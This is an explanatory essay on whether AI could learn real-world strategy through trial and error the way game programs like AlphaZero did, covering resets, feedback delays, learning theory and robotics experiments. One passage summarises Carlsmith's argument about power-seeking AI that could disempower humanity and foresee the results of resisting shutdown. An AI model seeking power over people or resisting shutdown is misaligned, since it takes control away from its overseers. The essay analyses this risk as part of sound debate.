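# Missing resets, slow feedback and ambiguous rules: can AI learn real-world strategy by trial and error?

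## How game-playing AI learns strategy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored highly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the method to Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program of the 1950s learned partly by playing against itself, and to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, which reached the level of human experts. Between 2016 and 2019, reinforcement learning with large neural networks and much more computing power helped produce programs that beat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and one that reached the top league of human players at StarCraft II.

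Playing these games well takes strategy in the ordinary sense, because a player has to give something up now for a better position later, against an opponent who is doing the same. Whether trial and error could also teach a program the kind of strategy that companies, governments and armies use depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

### One game, step by step

AlphaZero is a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training in enough detail to follow a single game of chess through the process.

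The game begins in a start state, which is the opening position. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto use "state" to mean whatever information the learner has about its surroundings at a given step. In chess, the state includes the positions of the pieces and a few other facts, such as whether a player may still castle.

The program then chooses an action, which in a game is a move. A neural network, whose settings start out random, takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move and a number that estimates how the game will end. The program then simulates 800 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has explored little so far. It picks a move with probability proportional to how often those lines went through it. A system's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it observes into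 an action.

The environment then responds. The rules of chess determine the new position, and the opponent replies. AlphaZero plays against itself, with the same network choosing the moves for both sides. This is *self-play*, training in which a system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play is convenient because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, from the first random moves to play that no human can match.

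When the game ends, the program scores it −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. This score is the *reward*, and the whole attempt, from start state to score, is an *episode*.

Now the program updates its network. For each position it has the network's forecast of the result (v), the actual result (z), the network's move probabilities (p) and the probabilities that the search arrived at (π). Training adjusts the network's parameters (θ) so as to shrink the quantity

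l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the forecast was wrong. The second is smallest when the network's own probabilities match those of the search, which are usually better because the search has looked ahead. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. Over many rounds, the network learns to guess what the search would have found without running it, and the next search starts from those better guesses.

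Then the board goes back to the opening position and another game begins. A *reset* returns the environment to an earlier state so that the learner can try another action from it. AlphaZero also uses resets within each game, because each of the 800 simulated lines starts from the current position on the board. This requires a *simulator*, a program that stands in for the environment and that users can run fast, copy and reset. The rules of chess are all a programmer needs to write a perfect one.

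Learning is still difficult because the score comes only once, at the end, and the move that decided the game may have come much earlier. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, between an action and the result that scores it. Course notes from Ontario Tech University give the example of a chess player who gains a decisive advantage thirty moves before the win. The notes add that a move that worked may only have been lucky, since opponents vary their replies. A single game is therefore not enough to tell whether the move was good.

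Playing many games can show how good a position is, as blackjack illustrates. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) reduce the game to 200 states, each defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as eleven. A program plays many hands with a fixed policy, such as "stop at 20 or 21, otherwise take a card". The value of each state is then the average score of the hands that passed through it, because luck averages out over many hands. Chess has too many positions to list this way, about 10⁴⁷ according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so a neural network has to apply what it learned from some positions to similar ones, and it still needs large numbers of scored games.

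### How much play it took

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess games took nine hours, or about 1,350 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, and after four hours the program was stronger than Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. AlphaZero did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, but apart from the rules they changed almost nothing in the method. According to *Learning to Play*, the surprising part was that one program design could be both general and strong.

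StarCraft II is a harder test because two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that neither can see in full, and a game takes thousands of actions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent in the first version of the program trained on up to 200 years of play in 14 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the stronger version that DeepMind (2019) announced that October. They trained twelve agents over 44 days, running 16,000 matches at once for each. This version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

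Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other. OpenAI (2019) estimated that its program, OpenAI Five, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game against itself over ten months. The program then beat the reigning world champions two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though OpenAI counted the many games that people abandoned as wins.

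The program needed so much play partly because the method makes poor use of old experience and so requires a continuous supply of new games. In small-scale tests early in training, Berner and colleagues found that learning from the same stretch of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. Data only a few minutes old also slowed learning markedly, because the policy had changed by then.

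Only AlphaZero learned from the rules alone. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. Vinyals and colleagues call this use of human data critical, because random exploration would almost never find the thousands of correct steps that an unfamiliar strategy takes. Plain self-play also tended to cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. To counter this, the team built a league of almost 900 past and present AI players, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

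OpenAI Five needed help with the horizon. A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, against about 80 moves in chess. A win at the end of all that is a thin signal, so the team wrote extra rewards by hand for things like collecting resources. They also set how far ahead rewards should count. At each step into the future the training multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below one, which gives an effective horizon of

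H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per decision, 0.133 seconds. With γ at 0.9993 the horizon is about three minutes. Stretching it to between six and twelve minutes made an already skilled agent win more often, with shrinking gains towards the top of that range. So the method can connect an action with a result thousands of steps later. In this case "later" still meant minutes.

### What came free with the game

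The researchers built a great deal, but the game already came with exact rules. Dota 2's rules run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody at OpenAI had to understand them all, since the game could run them. When the team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, the changed rules came in the same ready-to-run form. The researchers could also run as many perfect copies of the game as they could pay for, and resetting a copy after each game took only computing time. Each game also had an undisputed winner.

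The developers of these systems were fairly open about how much they depended on this. OpenAI wrote that its method can need an impractical amount of experience outside a game or simulation, but noted that it had also trained a robotic hand in simulation and then used it successfully on a real block. Berner and colleagues expect their approach to work on any two-sided, zero-sum contest (one side's gain is the other's loss) that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That covers a wide range of games but rather little else. Vinyals and colleagues were more hopeful that this sort of general-purpose learning might have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing."

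### A firm deciding whether to enter a market

In this report, an *institution* is a lasting organisation or system of rules run by people, such as a firm, court, market or government. *Strategic learning* means getting better at reaching long-term goals when other agents respond to the learner's actions.

A firm that makes kitchen appliances and sells them in one country is considering entering the country next door, where an established company has most of the sales. It could build a factory there, sell imports there at a low price, buy a small local maker, or stay out. The established company might cut its prices, sign the big shops to exclusive contracts, ask its government for a tariff, or do nothing. After about five years, the firm will know roughly whether the venture was profitable.

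| Part of the loop | AlphaZero at chess | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | In full view, and the same every game | Has it in part: the rival's costs and plans are hidden |
| Action | A legal move | Has it, though nobody can list all the options |
| Response | Exact rules and a copy of the program | Gets a real one, but lacks rules that would predict it |
| Score | A win, draw or loss, within minutes at most | Lacks a quick one, and the directors may not agree on what counts as success |
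| Update | An adjustment to the network | Has it: managers change their minds |
| Restart | At once, as often as needed | Lacks it |

If the firm imports at a low price and loses money, it cannot go back and find out whether buying the local maker would have gone better. The money is gone, the rival has signed up the shops, and officials have formed a view of the firm. AlphaZero, by contrast, explores 800 lines of play from a single position before choosing a move.

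The firm also cannot make up for this by making more attempts. If each market entry takes five years, 44 million in a row would take 220 million years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows how many attempts the firm would need and it surely does not start from random behaviour. But a large company may enter only a few dozen markets in its whole existence, no two of them alike. The contest is also not zero-sum, because both companies may prosper or ruin each other in a price war. The firm's problem therefore falls outside the class for which Berner and colleagues made their prediction.

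Whether AI could become good at problems like the firm's matters beyond business. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the argument that AI systems might seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity. He estimated the probability of that outcome by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The systems that worry him are better than the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as business, military or political strategy. They also make plans and have *strategic awareness*, which means that the models they plan with can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off. AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero,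 does not qualify because it models only the game of Go, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether AlphaStar plans in the relevant sense. His definition doesn't specify how a system would acquire strategic awareness. The results in games make trial and error the obvious candidate, but critics deny that its success there carries over to dealing with people.

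## The argument that institutions cannot be learned this way

The critics' case comes in several forms, and most of them fit three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs reached superhuman strategy in games through huge numbers of trials that were cheap, easy to reset and clearly scored.
2. Institutions do not offer trials of that kind.
3. Nothing else can take the place of such trials.

Therefore AI will not learn superhuman strategy over people as it learned strategy in games.

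The first premise is close to a matter of record, though AlphaStar complicates it a little because it began by imitating human games. The second needs some qualification, because websites run quick experiments on their visitors all the time. But few people would dispute it for decisions such as entering a market, passing a law or starting a war.

These two premises rule out only one way of learning. Someone could accept both and still expect AI to become a brilliant strategist by practising on a model of people, by studying records of past decisions, or by starting with so much general skill that a few real attempts are enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on Premise 3, which has to exclude all of these methods and any that nobody has invented yet.

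Human skill also poses a difficulty for premise 3. No general has fought 44 million wars, yet some generals are much better than others, so people must have some substitute for mass trials. A defender can reply that a general draws on evolution, military history and decades of living among other people, and that the argument concerns skill beyond that of the best humans. This reply seems fair, but it turns premise 3 into an empirical claim about how much skill these substitutes can produce.

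There is a strong and a weak version of the conclusion. The strong version holds that AI cannot learn superhuman strategy over people at all. The weak version holds that it can, but only at the pace of the real world, because some of the necessary information comes only from real attempts. A rough formula shows what the weak version commits someone to:

years of learning ≈ N × T / k

Here N is the number of real episodes the learner needs, T is the length of each in years, and k is the number it can run at once. If a program needed 10,000 market entries of five years each, and 100 firms at a time let it run one, it would take 500 years. If it needed only 100 entries, it would take five years. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores that some episodes teach more than others. On the strong version of the argument, no number of episodes is enough, while on the weak version N is finite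 and the dispute is over how large N is and how large k can get.

### Older forms of the idea

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, made a similar argument about people in 1973, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as finding a checkmate in five moves, with the "wicked", or stubborn, problems of social policy. A chess player can try a line of play in analysis and, if it fails, try another. A city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood cannot take it out again and put everyone back where they were. Rittel and Webber concluded that planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error, because every attempt counts. They also held that each wicked problem is essentially unique and that no final test shows whether a solution worked.

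This is about the closest anyone in this debate comes to the strong version of the argument, and it goes too far. Experience with one problem can help with another even if the two aren't identical. Cities learn from each other's motorways, and governments try some policies in one region first.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth used "wicked" in a slightly different sense, to describe learning environments where feedback is missing or misleading. He contrasted these with "kind" environments, where people get accurate feedback on their judgements. One of his examples is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his hands, so experience made him more confident without improving his diagnoses.

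Rittel and Webber treat wickedness as a property of the problem itself, while Hogarth treats it as a property of the feedback, which can be better or worse and which people can sometimes improve. The physician, for example, could have washed his hands, or left some patients' tongues untouched and compared the results. Premise 3 is therefore much less settled on Hogarth's account than on Rittel and Webber's.

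Engineers met many of the same difficulties when they tried to use reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles, six of which match the barriers that critics see in institutions.

| Barrier | Obstacles on the engineers' list | What it looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | Learning on the live system from few samples; training from fixed logs; safety limits that the learner must rarely or never break | There is often only one copy of the system, so the learner has to behave acceptably while it is still learning |
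| Slow feedback | Large or unknown delays, including delays in the reward | An advertising campaign or a drug treatment may take months to show its result |
| Unclear or changing rules | Goals that are unstated, mixed or sensitive to risk; conditions that are partly hidden or that change | A program that recommends films cannot observe its users' state of mind |

The other three are very large ranges of possible situations and actions, operators who want explanations, and the need to decide in real time.

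The list is good evidence for premise 2, since it comes from researchers at Google and DeepMind who wanted the method to work. But they did not treat the obstacles as permanent. For the problem of scarce samples, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggested measuring progress by the smallest amount of data with which training reaches a set level of performance. This is roughly N in the formula above, and they expected research to bring it down. They pointed to methods that start from expert demonstrations or plan with a learned model of the system. They thought an algorithm that dealt with all nine obstacles would apply to a vast number of real problems.

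They had in mind systems ranging from thermostats to data centres, as well as software that interacts with users. The nine obstacles do not include a rival who plans against the learner, so an algorithm that overcame them all might still be poor at strategy.

### Learning at the pace of the real world

The best-known statement of the weak version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because the outside world puts a "speed limit" on the development of useful applications. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly.

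Their main comparison is between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which was then used to improve the software. This loop resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but it took more than two decades instead of a few hours because safety limited how much driving each round could add.

They expect the same to happen in organisations, for three reasons. Much of an organisation's knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that nobody has written it down, so an AI system may have to learn separately inside each organisation. Privacy rules and trade secrets then make it hard to pool the results. Finally, advancing knowledge of, say, economic policy will probably require experiments on people, which have downsides for society. These problems all raise N or hold down k in the formula.

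The history of electric power shows how slow such learning can be. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Paul A. David on factories, where the benefits of electricity did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they had to experiment to learn how to organise the work.

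Part of the argument is a recommendation as well as a forecast. The pair write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow experiments for AI development to scale up rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they likewise say that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems. Limits that depend on people's choices last only while enough people keep making those choices. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but undecided commentary on the paper, raises the possibility that start-ups or countries with few rules might move first and outcompete more cautious rivals. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, entirely rejects the claim that there are strict speed limits.

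*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), published in May 2026, defends premise 3 in more detail. Reed was responding to the idea that once AI can do AI research, a data centre full of automated researchers could quickly make itself superhuman at everything. Reed doubts this because getting good at most things takes practice, and the automated researchers would have nothing to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that improved itself only against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the skills they are meant to measure.

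Reed argues that one obvious way out, learning more from each example, fails for most tasks because the examples do not exist in usable form. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. He compares learning from the advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the exception, because a written program is the work itself.

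Simulation is another possible solution, but Reed objects that the researchers in the data centre could not tell whether a simulated success was a real one. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. His further objection, which he calls more speculative and associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that customers partly decide what they want when they choose, so some of the data does not exist until somebody offers them the product.

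That leaves deployment, in which AI companies put systems to work across the economy and learn from what happens. Reed says superintelligence is possible and expects it to arrive this way, later and more publicly than many people predict.

Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and his claim about missing data is stronger than his examples support. He advises owners of private data to use their bargaining power, and he thinks Europe's long record in science and industry has left it with a lot of such data. If so, much of the relevant data already exists, and AI companies could buy access to it fairly quickly. He also accepts that a company could get the missing experience by building its own factories or taking over whole lines of business. That would still be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't require the rest of the economy to cooperate.

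The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman state the point about restarts most plainly in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they observe that a learner can reset a game of chess but not the real world. They add that the training signal may weaken sharply as the time horizon grows. But they do not defend the strong version either. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody may build an AI system that can form and carry out plans over years.

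Their supporting remark that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings is now dated. In 2026 Reed described practice environments made for reinforcement learning as a major driver of progress in AI. He adds that an engineer may spend a week building one such environment to correct a single observed failure, which suggests that the method has spread but is still laborious to use.

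So none of these recent writers holds that superhuman strategy over people is unlearnable.

### Whether extra skill would be worth having

Barak and Edelman mainly argue a different point, that greater skill at analysis stops helping beyond some distance into the future, however the strategist acquired that skill.

Barak and Edelman start from weather forecasting. An elaborate model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one. Further ahead, small unknowns grow until every forecast drifts towards the long-run average, and the elaborate model loses its advantage. They expect the same in business and politics, where plans run for years and depend on large numbers of people who are themselves hard to predict. They call such systems chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences at the start lead to large ones later.

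They imagine two competing firms to see what would follow. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive can follow the reasoning and check the result. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games, so they expect the all-AI firm to have a small advantage at most.

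This limits how much skill can help, regardless of whether anyone can learn it. Roulette players get plenty of quick, clearly scored trials, but a fair wheel leaves them nothing useful to learn. Designing a constitution may be the reverse case, since good judgement there could matter for centuries while nobody gets much practice. A perfect simulator of the kitchen-appliance market would remove the obstacle to learning, but if Barak and Edelman are right, it would also reproduce the market's unpredictability, and elaborate plans would fail in the simulator too.

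Narayanan and Kapoor make a related claim about particular tasks. In passages quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, they think that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can at least test these predictions.

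The most serious objection to the argument from chaos is that the comparison with weather may not hold. Weather varies within a limited range, and today's readings are almost useless for predicting where in that range it will be in a few weeks. Critics of the essay replied that wealth and technology have grown for a very long time without settling into a range, and that an early lead can last. A strategist who cannot foresee the distant future can still gather money, knowledge and allies, which are useful in most possible futures.

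Barak and Edelman could reasonably answer that a firm can measure money and market share as it goes along, so a human executive with good AI tools could pursue them too. The objection weakens the analogy with weather, but it doesn't show that the all-AI firm would win.

Speed is a better argument for that firm. *Lab vs. Life* notes that AI that thinks no better than a person might still have a large effect if it thinks much faster and in far greater numbers. In an unpredictable market, the side that notices and adjusts to a change first may do well without forecasting anything. The other firm would be slower because a human executive has to understand and approve each step.

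Barak and Edelman also cite evidence about people from the Swedish army's tests of recruits. Male chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

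The data are weak evidence. In the same data, executives' average score rises with firm size, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at those with 250 or more, as one would expect if the ability helped. Companies also choose leaders for charisma, connections and business sense, which the test does not measure. Finally, one can infer little about a system far outside the human range from a comparison among humans.

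In a comment beneath the essay, one reader argues that an AI system would need to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such strategy exists. This slightly overstates what they have to show, since they claim only that the balance of evidence is on their side. Another reader questions their division of jobs, in which scientists and engineers pursue short-term goals and executives pursue long-term ones. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, grew out of a research programme that Richard Hamilton began long before anyone knew whether it would work, and many executives worry mainly about the next quarter.

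The argument from chaos is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future, but a much weaker reason to believe in a general limit on what a better strategist could achieve.

### What would count against the speed limit

In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The two agree on a good deal. Cotra says the speed limit exists because developers have to wait for real-world data and because people are reluctant to act as guinea pigs. Narayanan accepts this and adds that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases for themselves, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real work.

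Cotra's doubt concerns *transfer*, the use of skills learned on one task to learn another. Data from games, code and simulated tasks is easy to produce. She suggests that after ten million practice runs on video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of long, real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. The figures are illustrative, but they would cut N in the formula by a factor of a thousand. She thinks the abilities still missing may be few and general, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. An AI company could develop these abilities internally and then use the finished system in the outside world, which would have had little warning.

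Narayanan agrees that this would count against him. Significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". The conversation also produced some more specific tests:

- A company develops a real-world skill entirely or mostly in the laboratory. Narayanan proposed this himself, and his examples are driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
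- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra suggested this, and Narayanan said that he would find it "super convincing".
- A general personal assistant appears in 2025 or 2026 that books flights and sends emails well enough, straight out of the box, for people to want to use it. This was also Cotra's suggestion, and Narayanan agreed that it would significantly change his assessment.

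Narayanan also says that a long delay is what he considers most likely and that nothing in logic requires it.

The two disagree more deeply about running a company. Narayanan is not convinced that superhuman skill at this is possible even in theory, because success means having an edge over competitors, who can use the same AI. Cotra accepts that the standard for success would keep rising, but she describes a world in which people remain chief executives on paper and have to let AI make every decision because all their competitors do. Narayanan replies that the world is heading that way gradually, over decades, and compares this to companies' dependence on the internet.

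His point about rivals is correct, but it only concerns the advantage of one AI system over another. Companies with the same excellent strategist would have no edge over one another, but a company without that strategist could still be at a hopeless disadvantage. Cotra worries about the case in which people are in that company's position.

The tests that the two discussed are harder to apply than they look. Cotra points out in the Asterisk conversation that outsiders usually don't know what an AI system trained on, so an assistant that books flights well might have transferred its skill from games or might have practised on thousands of real bookings. A year later Reed wrote that he had still seen no compelling evidence that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over broadly to tasks outside the training. He based this partly on the fact that AI companies hadn't advertised such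 a result, as he would have expected them to.

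## What a learner loses when it cannot start again

Knowing what resets do helps us judge whether anything could replace them. In a game, they help the learner in three ways, none of which is available to the kitchen-appliance firm.

A reset lets a learner compare two actions from the same state, as AlphaZero does when it tries different moves from one position. A firm sees only the outcome of the action it chose. If it loses money during a recession, it cannot tell whether its other options would have done even worse.

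A reset also lets a learner return to positions that are rare but instructive. Suppose that in the third year a fire closes the rival's main factory, and for two months the big shops will talk to any supplier. What the firm does in those two months may matter more than anything else it does in the country, and it gets only one attempt. A program with a simulator could replay them thousands of times. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Go-Explore, a program that could return to positions it had already reached. It did much better than the best programs without that ability at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that demands systematic exploration. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar benefit for simulated robots, which learned long tasks when training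 started them from many different arrangements of robot and object. Ordinary training kept revisiting the same few situations and stopped improving.

Finally, a learner with resets survives its fatal mistakes. AlphaZero could lose a game and start the next one at once, but a bankrupt firm learns nothing more. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, set out the arithmetic. If every step carries a chance ε of a mistake that nobody can undo, the chance of still being in play after t steps is

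(1 − ε)^t

A firm that runs a 5% risk of bankruptcy with each market entry has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them. A learner that becomes more careful with experience has better odds. Its chance of survival may level off above zero, whereas it would keep shrinking towards zero if the risk never fell below some fixed level.

Shaik and Venkataraman tested the effect on a simulated robot arm that moves objects around a table. As they brought the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets and stayed at zero for learners with them. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but the learners no longer got stuck, so the cause was irreversibility, not the task's difficulty. The researchers also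 trained a monitor to predict falls. It was very accurate, but in the harder versions it prevented almost no falls because the arm could not reach round in front of a sliding object.

### Jumping anywhere, restarting, or living once

Theorists classify learning problems by how much access the learner has to its environment. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines a *generative model* as access that lets the learner choose any state and any action and see a sample of what follows. A learner with this access could start from the weeks after the factory fire. In the standard *online* setting, the learner can restart only at the beginning, so it would have to play through the first three years again and hope for another fire. In the harshest setting, which is roughly the firm's, the learner cannot restart at all and has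 only "one unbroken chain of experience", as Sham Kakade's thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) puts it.

A *local simulator* lets the learner return to any state it has already visited, as a player can with saved games. This gives more access than restarting at the beginning, but less than being able to jump to any state.

Mhammedi and colleagues proved that a local simulator makes some problems learnable under weaker assumptions than earlier methods needed. Their learner starts with a set of candidate *value functions*, each of which predicts how much reward will follow from any action in any state. The set must include the correct function, and the situations that different policies lead to must overlap enough for one well-chosen spread of examples to cover them all. The earlier methods had to assume considerably more about the candidates.

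The improvement comes from repeating an action from the same state. Suppose the firm forecasts a profit of 10 million and makes a loss of 5 million. Either the forecast was bad or the firm was unlucky. If g is the forecast, m is the true average result and σ² is the variance due to luck, the expected squared error from a single trial is

(g − m)² + σ²

and from the average of K trials that start in the same state it is

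(g − m)² + σ²/K

As K grows, the luck averages out and only the error in the forecast remains. Until then, luck can change which candidate looks best, because the learner checks each candidate's forecast for one step against the same candidate's forecast for the next step, and some candidates' forecasts vary more than others.

The theorem still allows learning to require many samples. Its upper limit on the number of samples grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the episode's length multiplies the limit by 32. The method also takes an impractical amount of computation, and the faster algorithm from Mhammedi and colleagues needs stronger assumptions.

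It also does not show that resets are necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no method could succeed without resets under the same weak assumptions. Resets are not always sufficient either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a learner with only a set of candidate policies to choose from, and no value functions, can still need an unmanageable number of trials, even if it can return to every state it has seen.

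A much simpler impossibility argument applies to a learner that cannot start again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. No learner, however clever, can guarantee a good result. Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner gets resets or can make up for any mistake later.

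Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor for a demonstration when a situation is unlike those it has met before. If knowledge carries over between similar situations, and under some standard technical assumptions, the learner's average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), showed that some such assumptions are unavoidable, because without them a learner in general either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

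This guarantee is of limited use for superhuman strategy because it only compares the learner with its mentor. An AI system could meet it by learning to enter markets about as well as the executive who advises it. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result, by Kosoy in 2019, in which the learner can eventually do as well as possible even though its mentor does not. That result requires that the mentor never act unsafely and have some chance of taking the best action, and that the learner choose among a finite number of hypotheses about the world.

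### Robots that nobody resets

Robotics researchers have measured how much learning suffers in practice without resets. The question matters to them because, with a real robot, somebody usually has to put the objects back after every attempt.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered robotic hand to move a loose object to a particular position and angle. When the program received the object's exact position and an exact reward, it needed about 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. From camera images, it needed about 800,000 with resets and never reached the required accuracy without them. The programs that did well in training without resets did badly in tests from other starting positions, because the object had mostly sat near the goal during training.

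To solve this, the researchers alternated between training on the task and running a second policy, which they rewarded for pushing the object into unfamiliar positions. They also trained a network to compress the camera images. In simulation, the full system solved all three tasks they tried. With the second policy, the real hand learned to turn a valve in 17 hours and to slide abacus beads in 5, without manual resets, and succeeded from nearly every starting position. Zhu and colleagues did not also train the real hand with resets, so the hardware results don't show how much time resets would have saved. The real tasks were also easier to run without resets, because the valve and beads could not roll off the table.

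More recent work starts from large pretrained models, but objects that end up out of reach are still a problem. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on 16 simulated tasks of the form "put this object on that one", varying how often the simulator reset the scene.

| Reset of the scene | Success, OpenVLA model | Success, SpatialVLA model |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
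| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Returning the arm to its starting pose after each task, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate in the hardest condition to about 14%. When the simulator also reset the scene whenever an object had moved out of the robot's reach, the rate rose to 64%. The model could evidently do without most resets as long as the scene was reset when it reached a state it couldn't recover from.

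Models trained with a reset every four tasks even did better on crowded scenes than those trained with a reset before every task. When objects touched or overlapped, for example, SpatialVLA succeeded 64% of the time instead of 55%. This seems to contradict what Zhu and colleagues found, but both results probably have the same explanation, which is that a robot copes with new situations if it has practised from varied ones. Without resets, the object ended up in one place when the robot had a single goal, whereas the succession of different tasks in CRONOS scattered the objects.

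Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, trained a real robot arm without routine resets. They chose eight tasks in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, an AI model that interprets images picked a task that was possible in the current scene, giving priority to those the robot did badly. The average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, mostly because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The robot had also started with 50 human demonstrations of each task.

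A robot can open and close a drawer and leave it much as it was, but a company that enters and leaves a market changes it.

### What institutions have instead

Even so, institutions are not always living through a single unrepeatable life. Several substitutes do part of the work of a reset.

| Substitute | Compare actions from the same state | Return to a rare position | Survive a fatal mistake |
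|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a decision | Poorly, because people remember | No | Yes, if the reversal comes in time |
| Treating similar units differently at random | On average, but not for any one unit | Only if several units reach it | Usually, if the trial is small |
| Copying software exactly | Yes, for the software alone | Yes | Yes |
| Advising many firms at once | Roughly | Sometimes | Yes for the adviser, no for the firm |

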